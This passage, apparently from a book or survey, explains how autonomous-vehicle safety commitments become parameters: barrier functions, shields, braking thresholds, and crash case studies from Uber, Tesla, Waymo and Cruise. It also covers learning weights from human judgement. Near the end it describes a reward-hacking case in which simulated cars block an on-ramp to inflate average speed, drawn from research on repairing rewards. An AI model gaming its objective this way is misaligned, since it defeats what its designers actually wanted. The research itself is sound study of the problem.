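Control barrier functions avoid the grid. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list them among the methods for systems that change continuously. The designer writes a function h that is positive when the vehicle has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. A filter then accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h

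where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The vehicle may use up its spare room quickly while it has plenty, more slowly as the room shrinks, and not at all at the edge, so h never becomes negative. The rate parameter α determines how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge.

Take a car at speed v that can brake at b and has a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its spare room is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left after a full stop. Working out dh/dt turns the condition into a minimum for the braking u:

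u ≥ b (1 − α h / v)

At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter starts to brake when the obstacle is 80 m away. With α = 2 per second, it starts at 50 m. With a very large α, it starts at just over 40 m and brakes at nearly the full 5 m/s². At 60 m, the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s² if α = 0.5 and no braking if α = 2.

As with RSS, the same proof holds for all these settings if the car can brake at 5 m/s², but passengers would find some more careful than others. A commitment to avoid collisions determines h but not α, so someone has to choose α based on a fuller idea of care.

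### Thresholds relative to the safest action

The game treats every possible event as if it were going to happen, so on a street where any pedestrian might step out, the shield may block every action except standing still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses probabilities instead. Its driving example is a taxi whose specification might limit the probability of a collision to 0.5%.

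For each action, their software calculates the lowest probability of an eventual violation, assuming that the vehicle behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest action, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, it allows up to twice the lowest available risk:

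| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk the shield allows at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 40% |

In the first row, the shield blocks even a one-in-a-billion risk because a riskless action exists. In the last row, it lets the car take a 40% risk when it could have taken 20%. The shield therefore allows more avoidable risk as the danger grows, whereas most people would expect a careful driver to accept less in an emergency. The formula also omits the taxi's 0.5% limit, so in the third row the shield allows an action that breaks the limit even though the safest action meets it.

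Designers use a relative threshold because a fixed one can leave the vehicle with no permitted action, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. Jansen and colleagues say that designers can change δ during operation and set it to 1 in critical situations. A designer could also apply the fixed threshold whenever some action meets it and otherwise permit only the safest action. This would be closer to what the taxi's passengers were promised.

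Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey, as with the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk. The calculation assumes the safest possible driving after each action, but the shield then allows more risky actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields with relative thresholds give no overall guarantee. It also proves that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some drivers who would have stayed within it anyway.

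A small example in the spirit of their proof shows the difficulty. A car reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. At either, it can wait safely or take a 2% risk of a crash, and its overall risk must not exceed 1%. A car that takes the risk at only one junction meets the limit, but a car that would take it at both doesn't. The shield detects only the junction that the car has reached. To guarantee the limit, it must forbid the risk at at least one junction, so it will sometimes stop a car that was within the limit. The choice of junction also determines which pedestrians bear the risk, and the 1% limit gives no basis for that choice.

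Heck and colleagues' alternative shields track risk along the way. A pessimistic version treats unseen situations as worst cases, and in their tests it allowed the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. An optimistic version treats them as best cases and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third version, which they build gradually from recorded situations, guaranteed that risk stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the pessimistic one, but it can need a very large record.

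The period over which the shield calculates risk is another parameter. Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed number of steps because the probability of a violation over an unlimited period is often 100%. Their shield for the computer game Snake used 15 steps. If the number is too small, the vehicle can reach a situation where every available action is dangerous.

### What a parked car satisfies

A car that never leaves its garage satisfies a specification that only prohibits collisions. To require progress, engineers might add "eventually reach the destination". A shield that blocks only definite violations can't enforce this rule, because however long the car has waited, it could still set off later. A deadline makes the rule enforceable, but then the shield can guarantee arrival only if the model excludes traffic jams.

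Designers therefore usually rely on the reward to encourage progress, which the shield can hinder. Corsi and colleagues report that their simulated robot sometimes got stuck, which they call a known issue in shielding. If the shield's only rule is to avoid contact, it will let the car pass 10 cm from a cyclist.

### Rules that change during the drive

The robot in Corsi and colleagues' experiments discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety rule changes at every step. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games on their coarsest grid. Instead, they prepare a separate shield for each cell that an obstacle could occupy. When the sensors find several obstacles, the software combines the matching shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. It then removes states from which the robot could not continue safely.

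The dynamic shield treats everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle, so the robot must be able to stay within the area it has seen. This is more cautious than RSS, which lets a car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably. In 70 random tests on each grid, combining shields was almost always faster than recomputing them, by up to five times. The average time per step still ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, while the simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 s. The proof also assumes that all obstacles stand still, so it does not cover pedestrians.

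*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses what to do when a shield's model of the environment turns out to be wrong. Its specifications list assumptions about the environment separately from guarantees about the system. In the first test, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the pump cannot satisfy both guarantees.

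When a monitor detects that an assumption has been broken, the software weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If the guarantees are no longer achievable, the software weakens those too and computes a new shield. For the mine, the first guarantee became "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". Judged by the weakened rules, the adaptive shield succeeded in every evaluation, whereas a controller computed from the original specification always failed.

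Weakening either guarantee would have resolved the conflict, and the researchers chose between them by judging an explosion to be worse than a flood. The same choice might arise if a car's specification required 1.5 m of room for cyclists and forbade crossing a solid line, on the assumption that every lane is wide enough to follow both rules. In a narrower lane, the repair could reduce the cyclist's room or let the car cross the line, and choosing between them would require a priority between the rules.

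In the second test, the submarine in Seaquest began to lose oxygen twice as fast as the model allowed. The unrepaired shields failed, but the adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out. Its repair did this by removing two of the goals for rescuing divers. The reported success rate of 100% counts only the oxygen rule, so it doesn't show that the submarine kept its original commitments. The software prints a readable record of what it removed, and an auditor could use a record like this to find out when a vehicle's commitment had changed.

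The repaired shield blocks actions that would put a remaining goal out of reach, but it doesn't make the learner pursue the goal. The software also pauses normal operation during a repair, which is easier for a pump than for a car on a motorway.

### Shields from RSS, law and ethics

Hasuo's suggestion of using RSS as a supervisor is one way to build a shield. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version in which a simple controller makes the proper response until the gap is safe with some margin, and the ordinary planner then takes over again. This interferes more than the shields above, which let the learner choose any safe action. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that used RSS to mask unsafe actions during training and testing.

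Koopman and colleagues warn that a change in the environment, such as a sudden patch of ice, can make a situation unsafe even if every vehicle has followed the rules. The shield may then have no safe action available.

Other researchers build supervisors from legal or moral norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses a program to translate the current situation and the applicable norms into a logic of duties in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then checks whether an action breaks a norm. This supervisor punishes violations during training instead of blocking them. Neufeld reports that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment, so it avoids the problem of choosing a crash penalty. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes using such a supervisor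 as a shield that allows only actions that break none of the agent's moral duties.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. First, an action can be legal now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car may enter a junction on a green light and then have to stop on a pedestrian crossing because the road ahead is full. Alshiekh and colleagues' game would block this action if the model included queues. Second, the agent sometimes has no legal action and must pick an illegal one. A list of permitted actions can't guide that choice, but ranked rules could.

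### Learners that depend on their shields

A shield can hide the consequences of a bad choice from the learner. Suppose a car steers towards the kerb, the shield turns it away, and training credits the original choice with the reward for the corrected one. The learner then has no reason to stop steering at the kerb. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and conclude that the shield must stay on after training. Punishing blocked choices helps, but they say it doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions.

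In a 2022 study of the game Snake, Könighofer and colleagues compared the final policies of learners trained with and without shields. Shields improved performance during training in every case, but once the researchers removed them, most of the shielded learners behaved less safely than learners that had never had one. This happened even when learners received a negative reward for every blocked action.

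*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that is suddenly switched off. It proposes gradually lowering the probability that the shield is applied, so that the agent begins to experience the penalties for unsafe actions. A developer could do this in simulation but hardly on a public road.

Two results support keeping the shield on during training. In the 2020 Snake experiments, the learner won about 96% of games with its shield, compared with about 54% for an unshielded learner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an unshielded agent that earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. But a car that relies on its shield may be more dangerous than an ordinary one if the shield fails. The number of times the shield intervenes also reveals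 more about the underlying planner than a good record with the shield on, which reveals little.

### When a proof is better than a test

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, picked the five best of more than 250 policies trained to steer a simulated agent past obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a formal check of their neural networks still found inputs that would make each one act unsafely. In a further comparison, the policies had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without a shield and zero with one.

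The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the policies' actions, but checking every action multiplied computing time by 31 to 40. The researchers therefore proposed using it only in situations where they could not prove the policy safe. Because 100 trials without a collision had given false reassurance, the comparison supports using shields where engineers can state the rule exactly and model the motion well.

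Traffic is harder to model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers strict guarantees on the probability of harm, but only if the designer knows the dynamics that matter for safety. Nobody has an exact model of when a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Sensors add uncertainty too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) accounts for noisy readings by adjusting the probability that the learner chooses each action, instead of classing the action as safe or unsafe. When a shape might be a person, such a shield can make the car less likely to keep driving, but it doesn't rule that out.

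## Thresholds between detecting a hazard and acting on it

When a shape ahead might be a person, the software must decide whether to brake based only on the probability that it is one. Almost everything the sensors detect has some small chance of being a hazard, so a car that braked whenever the probability was above zero would hardly move. The car therefore brakes only when the probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20%, as in the "take care around pedestrians" example, reduces misses (not braking for a real hazard) but increases false alarms (braking when there is no hazard).

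False alarms can also hurt people. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 cars in its US fleet because the cars might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (Cruise, 2024) lists a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead among the possible causes. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had received three reports of rear-end collisions after such braking. Cruise replied that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

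### What a threshold implies about costs

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If braking prevents the harm, it costs (1 − p)F on average, while driving on costs pM. The car should brake when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the costs that would justify it:

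| Brake when the probability exceeds | How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 |

Setting the threshold at 50% implies that hitting a pedestrian is no worse than stopping for a shadow, so it is not a neutral choice. Even the 20% threshold implies that a collision is only four times as bad as a needless stop.

The ratio of 10,000 is plausible. Suppose one needless hard stop in a thousand causes a rear-end crash, and such a crash is a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Ignoring the annoyance to passengers, a miss is then 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a van is following so closely that one needless stop in ten causes a crash, the ratio drops to 100 and the threshold rises to about 0.01. The same commitment to protecting people therefore requires different thresholds depending on the traffic.

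At a probability of exactly 0.0001, the car brakes needlessly 9,999 times for every real hazard. Passengers would not tolerate this if such doubtful objects were common, so developers have a strong reason to raise the threshold. They could instead improve the detector or have the car respond more gently. If easing off is a hundredth as bad as a needless hard stop and prevents half the harm, it is worth doing even when the probability of a real hazard is only one in 500,000.

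All of this assumes calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the objects it gives a 1% chance of being a person are people. A neural network's confidence scores may not be calibrated. Suppose a car ignores objects that score below 0.0001. If one in a hundred objects scoring just under that threshold is a person, the car ignores risks 100 times as large as its designers intended. A threshold of 0.5 on an uncalibrated score also doesn't show that anybody valued the two mistakes equally. Very low probabilities are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.0001, testers would need about 30,000 objects with such scores, none of them a person.

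### Uber's one-second wait

A woman was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, one night in March 2018 when one of Uber's test cars hit and killed her. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but doesn't assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

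| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Unknown object, vehicle or bicycle by turns, not in its path | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in its path | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in its path | Began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in its path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

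The wait was a design rule that Uber called action suppression. The software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. Uber said it had added the wait because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. After the wait, the car braked if it could prevent the collision while staying within both limits. Otherwise, it alerted the operator and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

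Uber relied on the operator to keep its commitment to avoid collisions during tests. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

In the formula, action suppression held the threshold at 1 for one second, so the car would not brake however high the software's estimated probability of a hazard. The car travelled about 19 m in that time. Such a delay makes sense only if the operator can be trusted to catch every miss, yet the car did not alert her when the delay began.

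Removing the wait alone would not have prevented the collision, which was already unavoidable within the braking limits when the wait began. The software would only have started its gradual slowdown a second earlier. The jerk limit, a kind of setting also used in the comfort terms of benchmark scores, was especially restrictive. Starting from no braking, a car limited to 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and this car had 1.2 s. Police found that it could have averaged about 9 m/s² on that road. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to about 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

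Perception also failed. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. If it had identified her 5.6 s before impact, it could have slowed in time. But from 1.2 s before impact it had correctly placed an object in its path and still didn't brake hard because of Uber's rules, which was a bad translation of values rather than a perception failure. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they met them routinely. That omission was a value failure too, because the commitment covered those people.

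Uber disabled the car's original Volvo emergency-braking system whenever Uber's own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system would have started to brake 1.4 s before impact. The car would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's system on and put a second person in each car. The software now retained an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result may not hold at higher speeds. In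 Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. It braked earlier because of better perception and prediction, so the simulation didn't test the new emergency rules.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software a feature that it called "rolling stop". At an all-way stop, where drivers on every road must stop, the car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h) without stopping first. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions:

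- the driver had enabled the feature
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility
- every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The rule is defensible as an estimate of danger. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 2.5 m/s stops in about 0.6 m, and many human drivers roll through empty junctions. But the commitment at a stop sign is to obey traffic law, which requires a stop whether or not anyone is there. Perfect perception would not have changed the car's behaviour, so this was only a failure to translate the commitment. Tesla had in effect turned a legal duty into a cost that convenience could outweigh, as Gerdes and Thornton proposed for lane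 lines beside an obstacle.

The full stop also protects people the car has not detected. Under Tesla's rule, a cyclist's protection depended on whether the car detected her and on the thresholds for "relevant", "near" and "sufficient", which the recall report does not quantify.

Tesla recalled 53,822 cars after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, although no crash had exposed the problem and Tesla knew of no injuries. It disabled the "rolling stop" feature with a software update instead of lowering the permitted speed or tightening the conditions for its use. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla told owners that later releases would not contain the feature either.

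### Waymo's damage score

Hitting a plastic bag does less harm than stopping suddenly, so a car can be right not to brake even when its software has correctly detected the bag. The software therefore needs to estimate how harmful a collision with each object would be, as well as the probability that the object is there. If it underestimates the harm of hitting a solid object, the car may not avoid that object even with perfect detection.

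On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says such a collision could occur when four conditions held at once: the pole stood within the road boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; the perception system had given it a low damage score; it was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

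The commitment here was not to drive into solid objects. The recall report doesn't explain how the low score arose, so it is unclear whether perception or values failed. The software may have mistaken the pole for something soft, which would be a failure of perception. It may instead have recognised the pole but used a scoring rule that treated poles as harmless, in which case the rule was wrong and better sensors would not have helped. The missing road edge was a separate fault in the map.

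*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, asks how the low score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. The four conditions support this explanation, because a mapped edge, another object or the car's own route would usually have kept it away from the pole, so a wrong score rarely affected where it went. Testers could look for wrong scores by removing those other cues one at a time in simulation.

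Waymo updated the software and the map in all 672 affected cars by 6 June. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Waymo said the software update corrected the error that produced the low damage score. The new map added a hard edge between poles and the drivable surface, which provides a second safeguard if a damage score is wrong again.

### Cruise's decision to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

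Cruise designed its cars to "minimize safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). These goals can conflict, since staying put is safer for anyone trapped under the car, while pulling over clears the lane. The software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

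According to a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the laser sensors used for collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. It ranked a side impact as less severe, so it selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop after which the car would stay put. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software classed the location as unacceptable and the car drove on.

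According to Exponent, the root cause of the movement was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact. On that account perception failed, because the car would have stayed where it was if it had located the pedestrian correctly. But the rule for moving again also implemented Cruise's commitment poorly, because it treated an uncertain classification as certain. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until somebody checks, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.0001. No reasonable estimate could have been that low, because the car had just lost track of a nearby pedestrian and hit something that its software treated as a vulnerable road user.

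In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the Cruise car should have waited briefly for its remote assistants, who connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move on quickly. If so, public pressure made the designers treat false alarms as more serious, although missing a real hazard was no less serious than before. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also concerns when a stopped car may move again, after Waymo cars drove on while a school bus was still showing its stop signals.

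Koopman also criticises the Cruise car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph before the crash, while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software had detected her correctly, so perception doesn't explain the acceleration. She did leave the lane as predicted, but California law tells drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else her safety requires. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with that duty. The planner required only a clear path, whereas a careful driver would have allowed for the chance that something might send her back. Slowing gently would have delayed the car by a second or two and given it more time to react when she landed in front of it. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 s before impact would have avoided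 contact, but the car sent its command only 0.25 s before.

Cruise recalled 950 units of its driverless software in November 2023 and said a car with the update would have remained stationary. Cruise described the remedy only as an update to the collision-detection system, so it is unclear whether it corrected the estimate of where an impact occurred, made the rule for moving again more cautious, or both. The recall did not cover acceleration towards people in crosswalks. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars were using "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway", but it had not set a speed or distance for that commitment.

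## Setting parameters from human judgement and plain-language instructions

Researchers have tried to get the numbers that stand for "appropriate caution" from people other than engineers, by surveying them about risk, recording how they drive, asking them to compare drives, and letting passengers adjust a planner in ordinary language.

### Asking people how to share risk

The Munich planner needs weights for total risk, equality and the worst-off person. To find them, Geisslinger ran an online survey of nine questions. Each question offered two options, and in each option two people faced a stated probability of collision and amount of harm. Respondents chose as outside observers.

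Every answer rules out some combinations of weights. If ΔJ is a principle's cost in option A minus its cost in option B, a person who picks B implies that

w_B ΔJ_B + w_E ΔJ_E + w_M ΔJ_M > 0

In one question, option A was worse than option B by 0.4 on total risk, better by 0.4 for the worst-off person, and the same on equality. Anyone who picked B therefore gave total risk more weight than the worst-off. If several sets of weights fitted all nine answers, Geisslinger took the centre of the region those sets covered as the person's view.

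He analysed 247 sets of answers, after removing people who had answered any question in under two seconds. On average, respondents gave total risk a weight of 53.5%, the worst-off 34.7% and equality 11.7%. For 80.6% of respondents, a single set of weights fitted every answer, compared with about 7% expected from random clicking. The three principles therefore describe how most of these people chose. But most respondents were men in their twenties and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the averages can't be taken to represent society.

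The respondents' average weights also leave much for engineers to decide. In the earlier example of overtaking a cyclist, these weights favour the wide pass if the planner counts only total risk and equality. If the planner also includes the worst-off term, the car takes the close pass until the exponent γ reaches about 8, compared with 5 when all the weights are equal. Engineers choose γ without input from the respondents.

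People may also want different things as citizens and as customers. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that a car should minimize total risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. In a representative German survey about everyday traffic, Krügel and Uhl (2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*) found participants more generous and willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Survey respondents give up nothing by being generous, since they don't have to ride in the car as a buyer would. But a planner affects everyone on the road, including cyclists, who have no say in what the buyer prefers, so the outside observer's view seems the better guide.

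The way researchers pose the question also matters. In one experiment in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants stated how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before the car should protect them at the driver's expense. This threshold rose linearly with the driver's risk, with a slope of less than one, so participants would protect the pedestrians even when the pedestrians' risk was somewhat lower than the driver's. A planner could use that slope as an exchange rate between the two risks. But *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey whose participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this gave the best outcome, and weighting risks alone cannot reproduce that preference.

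### Learning a cost function from drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the costs or rewards that would explain it. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a common version. At each moment the planner generates a set of candidate motions, and the one closest to what the driver actually did counts as the driver's choice. The model assumes that drivers usually choose low-cost motions but not always:

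probability of choosing i = e^(−cost of i) / (sum of e^(−cost) over all candidates)

The software then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

This can answer the question of how many seconds of delay a metre of room is worth. In the kerb example, trajectory B gave the pedestrian half a metre more room than A and cost two seconds. Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers take B, and that 90% do so where it costs only one second. The formula gives

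0.5 w₂ − 2 w₁ = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

0.5 w₂ − w₁ = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

so w₁ is about 0.81 and w₂ about 6.0. These drivers behave as if a metre of room were worth 7.4 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the drivers considered only room and delay. If some of them were avoiding a puddle, the weight for pedestrians also reflects their wish to avoid it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If every driver had taken B, larger values of w₂ would always fit the recordings better, and only the method's penalty on large weights would stop w₂ from growing.

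Another assumption is that the recorded driving is worth copying. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) recommends the approach for driving because expert behaviour already reflects the rules and preferences developers want, but it also calls flawed experts a central concern. As with the RSS calibrations, the recorded drivers may do things they don't endorse, such as tailgating. Developers can choose their drivers more carefully or combine the recordings with other evidence. The cost function in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), for example, is learned from collisions and departures from the road as well as from expert behaviour. This would correct for driving that leads to a crash, but not for tailgating that hasn't yet caused one.

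### Which of two drives is more reasonable?

Demonstrations of dangerous situations are hard to collect, so *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a study mostly by researchers at the self-driving company Motional, used simulations instead. Annotators watched pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scene and picked the more reasonable drive. The 65 annotators, who had each reported more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, the choice formula above with only two candidates, to turn these answers into a score for each drive.

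They then tested how well different models could predict the crowd's verdict from how badly each drive broke 14 rules. One model was a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the answers. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, so the researchers used a decision tree trained on the data for those. The other two models in the table learned everything from the data.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs split 60–40 or closer | Pairs with over 90% agreement |
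|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median annotator agreed with the crowd's verdict on 84.1% of pairs, somewhat more often than the rulebook did.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, and the rulebook produced the same ranking because avoiding collisions with people is its highest priority. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. Only about 14% of the pairs contained a collision, so the learned models could get such cases wrong and still score well. Helou and colleagues suggest giving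 these pairs more weight in training but leave open how best to combine the data with expert judgement.

The crowd's answers also showed faults in the experts' numbers. The rulebook ranked a lane change higher because it kept the car farther from pedestrians who were off the road, but none of the 14 annotators preferred it, which suggests that the required distance was too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that passed pedestrians closely but slowly to one that left more room at a much higher speed. The rule already required more room at higher speeds, but evidently not enough. In a third pair, every annotator preferred the car to stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road rather than pass very close to a vehicle, although the rulebook gave staying on the correct side higher priority.

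Chang and colleagues later tuned the parameters of their own rulebook to these data, which raised agreement by less than one percentage point, to 81.8%. Using a separate order of priority for each scene raised it to about 86%, but they fitted each order to that scene's own answers, so the gain might not carry over to new scenes. The order might need to change between scenes because the default does not always match what people want. In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car and the default rulebook makes it swerve away, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached the car.

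### What to do when people disagree

Averaging people's preferred weights can produce a setting that matches nobody's view. For example, if half the public gives total risk a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. Geisslinger calls his own averages a compromise rather than a consensus. He proposes asking people in future whether they could accept a given set of weights, since someone may accept a setting they would not have chosen.

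Disagreement is also less of a problem than the overall figures suggest, because researchers can measure where it occurs. In the Reasonable Crowd, more than 90% of annotators agreed on 763 of the 1,682 pairs, while 180 pairs divided them 60–40 or closer. A developer could require the parameters to reproduce the majority's ranking in the first group and treat the second as cases where "reasonable" doesn't settle the ranking. This would fail if the people at risk were in the small minority that disagreed. The annotators all had long driving experience, and the scenes contained no bicycles, so the data can't show whether cyclists would accept what drivers consider a reasonable pass.

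### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

Learning a whole reward function from comparisons takes a lot of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn only a correction:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In one of their test cases, a simulated fleet of automated cars is supposed to keep highway traffic flowing. The hand-written reward is average speed, and the cars learn to raise it by blocking an on-ramp so other cars can't merge.

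To find such faults, the method compares drives by the trained cars with drives by a reference policy, in this case one learned from a few examples of human driving. It then fits g to the preferences. Where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the fitting discourages any change. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse drive's score over raising the better one's. The cars then train on the repaired reward, and the process repeats. Suppose blocking the ramp earns 20 points and letting cars merge earns 17. If nine people in ten prefer merging, the Bradley–Terry formula puts merging 2.2 points ahead, so g has to subtract 5.2 points from the score for blocking.

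Across four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives within the number of comparisons allowed, and its policies did better than the reference ones. In every task except traffic, it significantly beat every alternative at some stage. But the researchers generated the preferences by computer from the true objective, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice the blocked ramp. One of the paper's guarantees also assumes that people judge a drive by how good the decisions were, not by how it turned out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people do so when comparing whole drives.

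### Telling the planner "I'm feeling dizzy"

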